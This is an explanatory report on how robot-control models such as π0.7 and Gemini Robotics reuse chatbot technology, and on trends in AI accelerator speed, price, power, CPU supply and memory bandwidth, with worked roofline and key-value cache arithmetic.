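# Hardware trends and the convergence of digital and physical AI

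## What is physical AI, and what hardware does AI run on?

Physical AI is artificial intelligence that senses the physical world and acts in it through a machine such as a robot, a vehicle or a drone. Digital AI, such as a chatbot, takes in data and produces data such as text, computer code or images. Both depend on the same kinds of processors and memory, and since 2022 engineers have been building robot software from the models that power chatbots. Even if chips keep improving quickly, robots and other systems that run on them may not.

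### From camera to motor

*π0.7* (Ai, Amin and colleagues, 2026) describes a model of the same name that the robotics company Physical Intelligence built to control robot arms. In one test, the model had to put a sweet potato into an air fryer. The company had not recorded any robot doing this task, although similar appliances appeared in its videos of people and in outside datasets. The model could not do the task when simply asked to cook a sweet potato, but it did far better when a person gave it step-by-step instructions ("pick up the sweet potato", "open the air fryer"). The team then trained a second model on such instructions so that it could give them in place of the person.

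During one of those steps, up to four cameras, including one on each wrist, supply current images and a few frames from the preceding seconds, while sensors in the joints measure the arm's position. These inputs and the instruction go into a neural network, a program whose behavior depends on billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. The larger part of the network, with 4 billion parameters, started out as Gemma 3, a Google model that handles images and text. A smaller part, the "action expert", has 860 million parameters. It starts with random numbers and refines them in five rounds into a list of 50 target positions for the arm.

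Most of the company's robots take 50 targets a second, so one list covers a second of movement. A simple control program then compares each joint's target with its actual position and sets the motor's effort based on the size of the gap and how fast it is changing. The arm moves, the cameras pick up a changed scene, and the cycle starts again. Every physical AI system has some version of this sense-decide-act loop.

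The loop has a deadline, which a chatbot mostly lacks. π0.7's robots carry out only the first 15 or 25 targets in each list, which takes 0.3 or 0.5 seconds, before a new list replaces the rest. Computing a list takes 38 to 127 milliseconds on one H100, an NVIDIA data-center chip, so the new list arrives in time. The arm keeps moving during the computation, and the team trained the model to handle delays of up to 240 milliseconds.

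On tasks that appear in its training data, π0.7's success rate is often above 90%. On new tasks, or new pairings of task and robot, it is 60–80%. Ai and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot always tell which tasks are truly new because the training dataset is so large.

### Vision-language-action models and world models

π0.7 is a vision-language-action model, or VLA: camera images and an instruction go in, robot movements come out. The output is a row of numbers, one for each degree of freedom, meaning each independent way in which the robot can move. The five-fingered hand that Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, describes has 22 of them. To make a VLA, developers take a model that already connects pictures with words and continue its training on recordings of robots at work. For each moment in the recordings, training adjusts the parameters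 so as to raise log π(a | o, c). Here π(a | o, c) is the probability that the model gives to the movements a that the robot actually made, given what it observed (o) and the instruction (c). In practice π0.7's action expert optimizes an approximation to this quantity. The extra training has a price: according to *World Action Agent* (2026), a paper on robot manipulation, it may weaken the general understanding that made the original model worth reusing.

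A world model predicts how a scene will change, including in response to actions. π0.7 can use a 14-billion-parameter world model to generate images of what the cameras should see once the current step has succeeded. These images can show details that an instruction like "open the fridge door" omits, such as how to grip the handle. They were critical to success in a test where the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge, though the team had collected data only for the opposite direction.

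World models also have uses away from the robot, such as producing scenes for training. NVIDIA's *Cosmos 3* (2026) describes a home robot clearing a dining table, which would normally need one model to find the dishes and plan, a VLA to produce the movements, and a world model to simulate the results. Cosmos 3 combines all of these in a single network. After further training on robot data, a version of it scored 39.7 on a robot-control test where π0.5 scored 28.1, although π0.5 is two versions older than π0.7. *World Action Agent* points out that developers still need robot data to connect a world model's predicted images to movements.

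### What convergence means in practice

The most direct way digital and physical AI converge is through the reuse of digital models in robots. In 2023 Google researchers took a language model that could handle images and trained it further on 130,000 robot demonstrations. The result, RT-2, was the first vision-language-action model (VLA), according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. Its largest version was the most capable, but it needed four AI chips outside the robot and produced only one to three commands a second. Later developers chose smaller models and had them plan a sequence of movements at a time. The table shows the trade-off between size and speed, with figures from Understanding Robots and Ai and colleagues.

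| Model | Parameters | Time to decide | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-2, largest version (2023) | 55 billion | one to three commands a second | four AI chips outside the robot |
| π0 (2024) | 3.3 billion | 73 milliseconds for one second of movement | not given |
| π0.7 (2026) | 5 billion | 38–127 milliseconds for 50 targets | one H100 |
| GPT-6 Astra (2026) | trillions (estimate) | pauses of seconds between movements | too large to run on board a robot |

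Robots also learn in data centers, increasingly with help from digital AI. Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2.5 to partners in November 2026. For its training, the company's general-purpose model, Gemini 4 Argon, turned scenes from real cameras into thousands of simulated trials. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that success rates were 30–100% higher than the previous version's, depending on the task, and that humanoid robots sorting car parts at Mercedes-Benz factories succeeded 96% of the time. The training also used real demonstrations and 5,000 hours of touch data, so it is hard to say how much of the gain came from simulation.

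A third arrangement uses a general model as the planner. In Google's 2022 SayCan system, a language model broke "clean up the spill" into steps such as fetching a rag, and separate software moved the robot. Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a current version of this idea. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) explains that a developer registers a VLA or a navigation program as a tool. The planner calls the tool, monitors the video feed, and retries failed steps. Monitoring is the harder part, and the model correctly identified which fifth of a task the robot had reached only 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

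OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, can specify gripper positions itself, without the VLA. When the testing company Robocurve had it place a block in a bowl, it succeeded 95% of the time, compared with 5% for Anthropic's Fable 5. But it pauses for seconds before each movement, which is far too slow for most robot work.

Robots depend only weakly on the best digital models, the blogger ameliakmichael argued in August 2026. Robot developers mostly reuse small open models rather than the most capable ones. Once such a model can reliably pick out the objects on a table, a better one doesn't produce better movements, so a new chatbot release seldom yields a better robot. The blogger added that this could change if general models controlled robots themselves or built much better simulations. Early examples of each, Astra and Argon, appeared within about three months. The argument still holds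 for the part of a VLA that processes images and text, but it now looks too pessimistic about planning and training.

### Processors, memory and the links between chips

The *accelerator* is the chip that does a neural network's arithmetic, nearly all of which is multiplying large grids of numbers and adding up the results. It has thousands of small units that do this in parallel. The main kinds are graphics processors (GPUs) and Google's TPUs. GPUs became the standard hardware for neural networks after 2012, when AlexNet, a network trained on GPUs, won an image-recognition contest. An accelerator's speed is usually given in FLOP/s, the number of operations on decimal-point numbers it completes per second. The *CPU* is the general-purpose processor that runs ordinary programs, fetches data, and sends work to the accelerator.

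*Memory* holds the parameters, which have to move to the arithmetic units whenever the network runs. At 16 bits (two bytes) each, π0.7's 5 billion parameters take up 10 gigabytes; at 8 bits they take up 5, with some loss of precision. A model with a trillion parameters takes up a terabyte even at 8 bits, which is a large part of the reason no robot carries Astra on board. Data-center accelerators use high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips right beside the processor. Robot computers use LPDDR, the slower and cheaper low-power memory found in phones. In both, arithmetic speed has grown faster than the speed at which memory can supply data, a gap known as the memory wall.

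Links between chips matter when a model is too big or too slow to run on a single accelerator. To generate a set of images in 1.25 seconds, for example, π0.7's world model splits its large multiplications across four H100s and stores the numbers in 8 bits. Each chip holds only part of every result, so the four must exchange their parts before the calculation can continue. Slow links would erase much of the gain from the extra chips.

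The same hardware handles both *training*, which sets a model's parameters from data, and *inference*, which runs the finished model. By a common rule of thumb, inference takes about two operations per parameter for each token (a fragment of text or a patch of an image). Training takes about six, because the computer also has to work out how to correct each parameter. The larger difference is in volume, since training a large language model covers trillions of tokens and can occupy thousands of accelerators for weeks. An extra second matters little in a training step, but it is a long delay for a robot in the middle of a movement.

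### NVIDIA's three computers

NVIDIA (2024) describes robot development as work for three computers, all of which it sells. DGX systems in a data center train the models. RTX PRO servers run simulations using the company's Omniverse software and Cosmos world models. A Jetson AGX Thor inside the robot runs the finished model.

The argument for a separate simulation computer is that training data for robots is scarce. Language models could learn from the internet, but robots have no comparable source, and recording them at work is slow and expensive. Simulation can produce some kinds of training data in bulk. NVIDIA trained a grasping model, GraspGen-X, on billions of simulated grasps so that it would work with unfamiliar grippers. Video of people is another substitute, and NVIDIA used 20,854 hours of first-person video for its humanoid model, GR00T N1.7. For the on-board computer, NVIDIA offers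 a 4-billion-parameter version of Cosmos 3 that developers can adapt to a particular robot in about a day and then run on a Jetson Thor.

Training, simulation and inference are distinct jobs regardless of who makes the chips. The scheme's weak point is its assumption that inference happens on the robot. π0.7 runs on a data-center accelerator. Gemini Robotics 2.5 runs on cloud servers, which delays every command, according to UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots*. Google DeepMind has a separate, more economical model, Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, for robots that cannot rely on a network. In *A Roadmap for Physical AI Foundation Models in Robotics*, Ando (2026) argues that no single model can satisfy a robot's limits on delay, energy, heat and safety at once, and proposes dividing the work among the cloud, computers near the robot, and the robot itself.

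Humanoid robots already have some division of this kind. Their balance depends on small control models that, according to ameliakmichael, send commands to the joints hundreds to thousands of times a second. A distant server could hardly do that job, no matter how fast its chips were.

### From chips to machines

The argument that better hardware will lead to capable robots has three steps, and each needs its own evidence. Better chips give developers more usable compute, more usable compute gives them better models, and better models make better robots. A faster accelerator adds little usable compute if its memory cannot keep up or the data center lacks the power to run it. More compute improves a robot model only as far as the training data allows, and much of the robot data that developers want does not exist yet. The last step is also uncertain. Astra can put a block in a bowl 95% of the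 time, but the arm stands still for seconds between movements while a data center computes the next one.

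## How fast are AI chips improving?

The peak speed of AI accelerators doubles every 1.4 to 2.3 years, depending on which chips researchers count and how they treat one-time jumps, such as the arrival of a new kind of arithmetic unit. A doubling time of T years means annual growth of 2^(1/T) − 1, which is 62% for T = 1.43 and 35% for T = 2.3. After ten years, chips would be about 127 times as fast at the first rate and about 20 times as fast at the second.

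### Two estimates of the trend

The slower estimate comes from *Trends in machine learning hardware* (2023), a study of 47 accelerators by the research organization Epoch AI. Speed at 32 bits per number (FP32) doubled every 2.3 years, close to the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Developers who switched from FP32 to 16-bit numbers (FP16) on *tensor cores*, circuits that multiply small grids of numbers in one step, gained roughly another factor of ten in speed. At the FP32 doubling rate, that gain would have taken more than seven years.

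Epoch AI now has data on more than 180 accelerators, and the growth rate has barely changed. Their 16-bit speed grows 36% a year, again doubling every 2.3 years. This estimate covers ordinary arithmetic units and counts gains from tensor cores and lower-precision number formats separately. Epoch AI's newer overview, *What you need to know about AI chips*, puts growth since 2015 at about 1.6 times a year, presumably because it includes those gains.

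That almost exactly matches the faster estimate, from January 2026. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) uses the specifications of 102 GPUs that NVIDIA released between 2007 and 2025. For each property, the paper fits the curve Y = αe^(βt), where t is the year, by fitting a straight line to the logarithm of Y. The doubling time is then ln 2 / β. For each number format, the paper uses the fastest units on each GPU, so its 16-bit series switches to tensor cores when they first appear in 2017.

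By this method, 16-bit speed doubled every 1.43 years and 32-bit speed every 1.67 years. Price doubled every 5.03 years and power draw every 15 years. Power draw rose so slowly partly because a standard server slot supplies about 300 watts, and most of the 102 GPUs stay within that limit. For the fastest GPU of each year alone, price doubled every 3.4 years and power draw every 8.5 years.

Del Sozzo and colleagues give two reasons why Epoch's rate is lower. Epoch's sample includes many devices that few people use for AI, whereas NVIDIA has over 90% of the data-center GPU market. Tensor cores also take up chip space that ordinary cores would otherwise fill, so a series that leaves them out misses what the designers did with that space. Both are good points about measuring what buyers got. For forecasting, it is more useful to separate out tensor cores, as Epoch does, because a chip can gain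 them only once.

The MIT series contains other gains of that kind. GPUs before 2016 had no 16-bit hardware, so the team used the 32-bit speed of those chips instead, and the later switch to 16 bits appears as growth. The team's 32-bit series also includes TF32, a tensor-core format that keeps only 19 bits.

Both groups use the maximum speeds in manufacturers' specifications. Epoch AI estimated that AI training reaches 20–70% of the maximum in practice, partly because memory cannot always deliver data fast enough.

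### Where the speed comes from

Smaller transistors are the oldest source of speed gains, because they let designers fit more arithmetic units into the same area. NVIDIA's A100, from 2020, has 54 billion transistors. Its newest accelerator, Rubin, has 336 billion and is made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC on a 3-nanometer process, according to the industry site Hashrate Index. The transistor count rose sixfold in six years while 16-bit speed rose about thirteenfold, so transistors account for a large part of the gain but not all of it.

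Some of those transistors sit on extra silicon. A lithography machine can print only a limited area at once, and NVIDIA's dies (single pieces of silicon) had grown close to that limit. Larger dies also tend to have more defects, so NVIDIA enables at most 16,896 of the 18,432 ordinary cores on the H100's die, leaving spares to replace faulty ones. NVIDIA began joining two dies in one package with its Blackwell generation in 2024, and Del Sozzo and colleagues count the pair as one GPU. The B200, a Blackwell chip, is 2.2 times as fast as the single-die H100 at 16 bits, so each of its dies is only about a tenth faster.

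The largest single jump came from tensor cores. The first version could multiply two 4×4 grids of numbers in one clock cycle. That takes 64 multiply-and-add steps, four for each of the 16 numbers in the result, while an ordinary core does one step per cycle. In Epoch's data, peak 16-bit speed rose from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of April 2016 to about 120 trillion on the V100 of June 2017, a factor of six in 14 months.

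Coarser number formats make chips faster because multipliers for shorter numbers need less area and each byte from memory carries more numbers. Halving the bits usually doubles the speed. Designers have also reduced the chip area for formats that AI does not need, such as the 64-bit numbers often used in scientific simulations. NVIDIA's 64-bit speed peaked with the H100 in 2022, and by 2025 AMD's best accelerator was 63 times as fast as NVIDIA's at 64 bits.

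The last source is electricity, as part of the apparent gain in chip speed comes from building larger machines that draw more power. NVIDIA's first data-center GPU drew 171 watts in 2007, and the B300 draws 1,100. The figure for Rubin is 2,300 watts, up from an earlier plan of 1,800, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly boosts Vera Rubin performance to ward hyperscalers off AMD Instinct*.

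### Huang's law and the limits of short numbers

NVIDIA reports much faster progress than either research group does. The best-known presentation of "Huang's law", named after chief executive Jensen Huang, was at the Computex trade show in 2024, where the company showed a thousandfold gain in eight years. Performance rose from 19 trillion operations per second on the P100 of 2016 to 20,000 trillion on the B200 of 2024. That would be a doubling every 0.8 years, or growth of 138% a year. The highest rate that Del Sozzo and colleagues found in any series was 73% a year.

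The two numbers measure different work, 16-bit arithmetic for the P100 and 4-bit arithmetic with *sparsity* for the B200. Sparsity doubles peak speed by skipping zeros, but it requires at least two numbers in every group of four to be zero. Few models meet that condition unless developers prepare them for it. Speeds without sparsity are called *dense*.

The thousandfold gain can be split into three factors using Epoch's chip data. Speed rose about 6.3 times from the P100 to the V100, which introduced tensor cores. Dense 16-bit speed then rose about 18 times from the V100 to the B200. Switching from dense 16-bit to sparse 4-bit arithmetic on the B200 gives another factor of 9, for a total of roughly 1,000 (6.3 × 18 × 9).

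The factor of 18 is the part most likely to help predict future growth. It works out to 54% a year over just under seven years. A factor of two comes from putting two dies in the package, and without that the rate is about 39% a year, close to Epoch's long-run 36%. The research groups therefore mostly agree once the one-time gains are excluded.

Shrinking number formats is the clearest case of a gain that has to end. Each halving of the number of bits roughly doubles the speed, so the three halvings from 32 bits to 4 give a speedup of about 8 times. Only two more halvings are possible before a number is a single bit, which would add at most another factor of four. Accuracy will probably become too low before then, since four bits can represent 16 values and two bits only four. Converting a model to such short numbers also takes extra computation and often requires tuning for the particular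 model and data. Epoch AI sees "little or no room to shrink further". Del Sozzo and colleagues, who describe shorter numbers and multiple dies as short-term solutions, doubt that the trends they measured will continue at the same rate.

Rubin is the best evidence that chips can keep getting faster without going below 4 bits. It does 3.5 times as many dense 4-bit operations per second as the B200, but only 1.8 times as many at 16 bits. NVIDIA has evidently given more of the chip to low-precision arithmetic, much as it earlier took space from 64-bit arithmetic. Developers who still use 16 bits for much of their work can also gain speed by switching to lower precision. Both options can extend the gains, probably by several years, but a chip has limited space to devote to low-precision arithmetic.

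### From the A100 to Rubin

The table gives speeds in PFLOP/s, or quadrillions (10^15) of operations per second. Most of the figures come from Epoch AI and NVIDIA, but the B200's memory bandwidth and dense 8-bit and 4-bit speeds come from *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a page by the cloud provider CUDO Compute. The A100's bandwidth and power come from NVIDIA's data sheet for the 80-gigabyte version.

| Chip | Date | Dense FP16 | Dense 8-bit | Dense FP4 | Sparse FP4 | Memory bandwidth | Power |
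|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | November 2020 | 0.31 | 0.62 (integers) | not supported | not supported | 2.0 TB/s | 400 W |
| H100 | September 2022 | 0.99 | 2.0 | not supported | not supported | 3.3 TB/s | 700 W |
| B200 | March 2024 (announced) | 2.2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 8 TB/s | 1,000–1,200 W |
| Rubin | second half of 2026 | 4.0 | 17.5 | 35 | 50 | 19.2 TB/s | 2,300 W (reported) |

In the about four years between NVIDIA's H100 and Rubin chips, dense 16-bit speed rose fourfold, doubling every two years, while dense 8-bit speed rose almost ninefold, doubling every 1.3 years. The 8-bit figure is closer to what AI companies gained, since the common formats for AI are now 8 and 4 bits. However, the 8-bit gain depended more on choices about chip area that NVIDIA cannot keep repeating.

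Announced speedups depend on whether they compare dense or sparse figures. At Rubin's launch in January 2026, Tom's Hardware reported a promise of five times Blackwell's speed for running models. That ratio compares Rubin's 50 PFLOP/s, which NVIDIA labels as a sparse specification, with Blackwell's dense 10 PFLOP/s. The ratio is 3.5 when both figures are dense and 2.5 when both are sparse.

Announced specifications can also fall. At the January launch, NVIDIA gave Rubin's memory bandwidth as 22 terabytes a second. In February 2026 the chip-industry newsletter SemiAnalysis reported that memory makers were struggling to meet this target and that the first chips would probably be closer to 20. NVIDIA now specifies 19.2, which is still 2.4 times the B200's bandwidth and an unusually large increase for memory.

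### Price and energy

The best AI chips are getting more expensive, but their speed is rising faster than their price. NVIDIA's flagship cost $5,700 in 2016 (P100) and $34,000 in 2022 (H100). Epoch AI calculates that the H100 does 17 times as much computation per dollar, but this comparison seems to use the H100's speed at 8-bit precision and the P100's at 16-bit. With both at 16-bit, the H100 is 52 times as fast and costs six times as much, so it does about nine times as much computation per dollar.

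A more careful measure, from Epoch AI, divides the combined performance of the chips companies bought in each quarter from 2023 to 2025 by the money spent on them. To stop number formats from inflating the result, Epoch multiplied each chip's operations per second by the number of bits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long scores no higher. Performance per dollar grew 49% a year, doubling every 1.7 years. This is further evidence against the view that progress depends mainly on shorter numbers.

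The 49% figure is weak evidence of a trend, however, because it averages a period of slow growth and a single change of chip generation. Performance per dollar grew just 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as Blackwell chips took over. Epoch's 90% range for the figure is 36–66%. Profit margins also affect it. Google's TPU v6e offers about two and a half times the average performance per dollar, but Epoch prices it at what Google pays its manufacturing partners, while NVIDIA's prices include NVIDIA's margin. Computing could therefore get cheaper through stronger competition as well as better chips.

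The usual figure for energy efficiency comes from Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024), and amounts to a doubling about every two years. It is not clear that Rubin matches this rate. If the reported 2,300 watts is right, Rubin performs about 1.7 trillion dense 16-bit operations per second per watt, compared with 1.8 to 2.2 trillion for the B200, depending on whether the B200 runs at 1,000 watts or at the 1,200 that Andy Sun lists for some systems. At 4 bits, Rubin is 1.5 to 1.8 times as efficient as the B200, while two years of 40% improvement would have made it about twice as efficient.

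NVIDIA's *Why Performance per Watt Is the Ultimate Metric for AI Infrastructure Efficiency* argues for measuring whole systems rather than single chips. Large models now run across many GPUs, and the fast links that joined eight GPUs in the H100's generation join 72 in a Blackwell or Rubin rack. By NVIDIA's figures, a Rubin rack produces up to ten times as many tokens per megawatt as a Blackwell rack. That figure is for one model, in a type of use that suits the new hardware, and NVIDIA warns that it may change.

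Trends in FLOP/s can understate how much more useful AI hardware has become for inference. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports on a new index that rates hardware for running models by its memory and interconnects as well as its arithmetic. By that index, the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, while its 8-bit arithmetic capacity grew 2.6 times. Trends in FLOP/s also understate electricity use. NVIDIA rates a Rubin rack at a maximum of 227 kilowatts, or 3.2 kilowatts per GPU once the CPUs, switches and other parts are included.

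### CPUs

The fastest NVIDIA GPUs gained 69% a year in 16-bit speed. Intel's desktop CPUs improved slightly faster than that in the late 1990s, according to Del Sozzo and colleagues. At the time, each generation of smaller transistors also used proportionally less power, so chips got faster without getting much hotter. That effect faded in the 2000s, and CPU progress slowed. GPUs have kept up their pace partly through higher prices and power use, which the CPUs of the 1990s mostly did not need.

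CPU speed matters more now that AI models work as agents. An agent repairing software alternates between an accelerator, which generates commands such as one to run the program's tests, and a CPU, which executes them and returns the results. If a ten-minute job spends six minutes on the accelerator and four on the CPU, doubling the accelerator's speed shortens the job to seven minutes, and even an infinitely fast accelerator would leave four. Training an agent involves huge numbers of such runs. Robot simulation divides the work similarly. Accelerators can calculate much of the physics and draw the images, while CPUs load the scenes, run the rest of the simulation program and send work to the accelerators.

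NVIDIA's answer is its own CPU, Vera, which has 88 cores and up to 1.5 terabytes of memory. Each Rubin rack contains one Vera for every two GPUs. A planned data center for Japan's national physical AI program uses the same ratio, with 13,750 Vera CPUs and 27,500 Rubin GPUs. NVIDIA also offers racks of Vera CPUs alone. CUDO Compute lists Vera as having three times the memory capacity of its predecessor, Grace, and repeats NVIDIA's claim that Vera processes data twice as fast. NVIDIA originally paired Grace with the H100's generation of accelerators, and Rubin is almost nine times as fast as the H100 at 8-bit precision. If NVIDIA's figures are representative, CPUs are speeding up less than GPUs, so the CPU's share of an agent's working time will tend to grow.

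Buyers were already short of CPUs in early 2026. In February, RTÉ reported that Intel had warned Chinese customers of waits of up to six months for some server CPUs, and that Intel's server CPU prices in China had risen by more than 10%. Quartz reported that waits for AMD's had reached eight to ten weeks. According to TechSpot, one server manufacturer told Nikkei Asia that its waits had grown from two weeks to several months. Analysts at KeyBanc estimated that Intel and AMD had sold all the server CPUs they could make that year, Wccftech reported.

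Explanations for the shortage differ somewhat. KeyBanc attributed it to cloud companies replacing older CPUs. Fusion Worldwide's *Server CPU Shortage 2026* attributes it to AI agents, and notes that AMD doubled its forecast for the server CPU market to $120 billion because of them. Fusion distributes chips and gains from urgent orders, but AMD's forecast is harder to dismiss. The two explanations are compatible, since a cloud company that expects more agents has a reason to modernize its servers. Intel makes many of its CPUs in its own factories, but AMD has to compete for manufacturing capacity with other chip designers, including those that make accelerators. A rush to build more accelerators can therefore leave fewer CPUs to run alongside them.

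## Why does memory limit what AI chips can do?

An accelerator reaches its peak speed only while its arithmetic units have numbers to work on. Most of those numbers sit in separate memory chips, and when a language model generates text, fetching them usually takes far longer than the arithmetic. In that case, doubling the accelerator's FLOP/s without improving its memory would barely speed up text generation.

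### The memory wall

In 1995 the computer scientists William Wulf and Sally McKee coined the term "memory wall" for this problem. *AI and Memory Wall* (Gholami, Yao and colleagues, 2024) explains the reasoning with the example of a processor that finds 80% of its data in a cache, a small, fast memory on the chip, and fetches the other 20% from DRAM, the main memory. Suppose the processor can complete one operation per clock cycle when it isn't waiting for data, and each fetch takes t cycles. Fetching then takes an average of 0.2t cycles per operation. Once t exceeds 5, fetching takes longer than the arithmetic, and a faster processor would only spend more of its time waiting for data.

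Wulf and McKee expected computers to hit this wall because processors and DRAM were both improving exponentially, but processors at a much higher rate. The gap did widen over the following decades. Gholami and colleagues found that over 20 years the peak speed of server chips rose 60,000-fold, DRAM bandwidth 100-fold, and the bandwidth of links between chips 30-fold, or 3.0, 1.6 and 1.4 times every two years. In its 2023 study of accelerators, Epoch AI found a narrower gap, with memory bandwidth doubling every 4.1 years and arithmetic speed every 2.3. Part of the growth in arithmetic speed came from using shorter numbers, which also reduce the load on memory because each one takes up fewer bits. The imbalance between arithmetic and memory has therefore probably grown by less than the 600-fold implied by Gholami and colleagues' figures for chip speed and DRAM bandwidth.

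Gholami and colleagues also timed real models on an Intel server CPU. GPT-2 and BERT-Base have almost the same design and need about the same number of operations, yet GPT-2 took much longer at every text length. BERT processes all the tokens in a text together, while GPT-2 generates them one at a time, and the processor has to read the model's parameters again for each one.

### The roofline rule

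Engineers estimate the speed that a chip can reach on a given job with the roofline rule:

attainable FLOP/s = min(P, B × I)

Here P is the chip's peak speed, B is its memory bandwidth in bytes per second, and I is the job's arithmetic intensity, the number of operations per byte moved from memory. On a graph of speed against intensity, the rule gives a line that rises until I = P/B and then stays flat. Memory bandwidth limits speed on the rising part, and the chip's peak arithmetic speed limits it on the flat part.

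The survey *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (Patel and Singh, August 2026) lists the figures needed to calculate when memory limits recent chips. From NVIDIA's A100 to its B200, dense 16-bit speed rose about sevenfold, but memory bandwidth rose only fourfold. A job therefore needs about 281 operations per byte moved from memory to keep a B200 fully busy, compared with 156 on the A100.

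All of that increase had happened by 2022, when the H100 already needed about 295 operations per byte at 16 bits. NVIDIA has since put more emphasis on memory. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100 but 43% more bandwidth, and from the B200 to Rubin, bandwidth rose more than 16-bit speed. At 8 bits, the gap is still widening. The H100 needs about 600 operations per byte and the B200 needs 625. Rubin needs even more, because it has 3.5 times the B200's 8-bit speed but less than three times its bandwidth.

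### One user, then many

A model with 70 billion parameters (or weights), stored at 8 bits each, takes up 70 gigabytes. If the model uses all of them for every token, the chip has to read all 70 gigabytes from memory for each token it generates. A B200 moves 8 terabytes a second, so each read takes 70 / 8,000 seconds, or about 9 milliseconds, which limits a single user to about 114 tokens a second. The arithmetic for one token is 140 billion operations, which the chip could finish in 0.03 milliseconds, so its arithmetic units are idle more than 99% of the time. Splitting the weights across several chips raises the limit because the chips read in parallel, but each chip is idle just as much of the time.

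Serving many users at once, called batching, eases this limit. The chip reads each weight once and applies it to every user's next token. With one user, intensity is 2 operations per byte (a multiplication and an addition for each one-byte weight). With 100 users it is 200, and the chip produces 100 tokens in almost the same time as one. On these figures, arithmetic becomes the limit only at about 312 users.

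Reading a prompt has the same advantage, because the chip can process all its tokens together. A 1,000-token prompt has an intensity of about 2,000 and takes 28 milliseconds at peak speed, roughly as long as writing three tokens. Engineers call the reading phase *prefill* and the writing phase *decode*. Like prefill, training handles many tokens at a time, so it depends more on arithmetic and on the links between chips.

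### What long conversations cost

All users share the weights, but each has a separate conversation. For every token in it, the model stores two lists of numbers, a key and a value, in each of its layers, and the chip reads all of them to compute the next token. Without this key-value cache it would have to reprocess the whole conversation each time. At 16 bits per number, the cache takes up

2 × L × h × d × n × 2 bytes,

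where L is the number of layers, h the number of key-value heads (parallel sets of keys and values in a layer), d the count of numbers in each key or value, and n the number of tokens. The first 2 stands for the key and the value, and the last for two bytes per number. Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers, 8 such heads and 128 numbers per head, so each token adds about 0.33 megabytes.

The table applies this to a B200, which has 192 gigabytes of memory, using 8-bit weights. The speeds are upper limits that assume full use of the chip's memory and bandwidth.

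| Tokens per conversation | Cache per user | Users that fit | Tokens a second per user | Tokens a second in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 1.3 GB | 90 | 42 | about 3,800 |
| 32,768 | 10.7 GB | 11 | 43 | about 470 |
| 131,072 | 42.9 GB | 2 | 51 | about 100 |

At the longest length, the two users together get fewer tokens than a single user with a short prompt would. Batching cannot fix this, because a cached number is useful only to the user whose conversation it came from. For this model, the chip performs about 8 operations per byte of cache, however many users there are.

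Developers have redesigned their models to shrink the cache. At 131,072 tokens, Llama 2 7B would need 68.7 gigabytes of cache, five times the size of its weights. Llama 3 8B needs 17.2 gigabytes because several parts of a layer share the same keys and values. DeepSeek's models compress keys and values together, which Patel and Singh estimate shrinks the cache roughly tenfold compared with the original design.

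A measured result agrees fairly well with this arithmetic. In October 2025 NVIDIA reported that, in a benchmark run by SemiAnalysis, a B200 running Llama 3.3 70B produced 10,000 tokens a second while each user received 50, which means the chip served about 200 users at once. The weights were in NVIDIA's 4-bit format and took up 35 gigabytes, and the conversations must have been short for so many caches to fit. If they averaged 1,500 tokens, the bandwidth limit would be about 60 tokens a second per user with 16-bit caches, or 95 with 8-bit caches.

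Operators can trade some of that total output for speed. Tom's Hardware's *InferenceMax AI benchmark tests software stacks, efficiency, and TCO* explains that serving many clients at once makes the best use of a GPU, while a smaller batch gives each client faster answers at a higher cost per token.

### Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index

AI agents make memory matter more. An agent's conversation grows with every file it opens and every command it runs, and each new request repeats most of what came before. According to SemiAnalysis, these long conversations strain HBM capacity, so operators have to move some caches to ordinary memory or solid-state drives and bring them back efficiently. A chip's FLOP/s rating doesn't measure how well it handles this.

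Jason Li designed Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index to fill that gap. *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) introduced the index on November 9. The index estimates how many agent requests a chip can serve at the same time. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, describes the standard workload, in which each request starts with 262,000 tokens in the cache and adds about 1,000 new ones. Arithmetic speed affects how quickly the chip processes the new tokens. Memory capacity determines how many caches fit, memory bandwidth determines how fast the chip can read them, and the links between chips determine how well several chips can share one model. Support for short number formats helps with all of these.

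By this index, a GB300, NVIDIA's most advanced Blackwell chip, has eight times the capacity of an H200. The closely related B200 has only about 2.5 times the H200's peak 8-bit speed and 1.7 times its bandwidth. A simplified calculation shows how modest gains can multiply. A trillion-parameter model at 8 bits takes up a terabyte. Split across the eight linked H200s in a server, it uses 125 of each chip's 141 gigabytes and leaves 16 for caches. The GB300 can calculate directly with 4-bit weights, which halves the model's size, and its links join 72 chips, so the same model uses 7 of each chip's 288 gigabytes and leaves 281.

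Limited bandwidth prevents a GB300 from using all its extra memory at the same speed as an H200. An H200 reads its whole memory in 29 milliseconds. In that time, a GB300 can read about 235 gigabytes, of which 228 could be caches, still 14 times as much cache per chip as on the H200. The calculation ignores the time spent on arithmetic and on sending data between chips, which Epoch's index includes.

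In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li then applied the index to estimates of all AI chips sold to date. Agent capacity grew 4.6 times in the year to the second quarter of 2026, with a 90% range of 4.2 to 5.1, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6 times. Blackwell chips account for most of the difference because they supply about 73% of the agent capacity but only half of the peak arithmetic.

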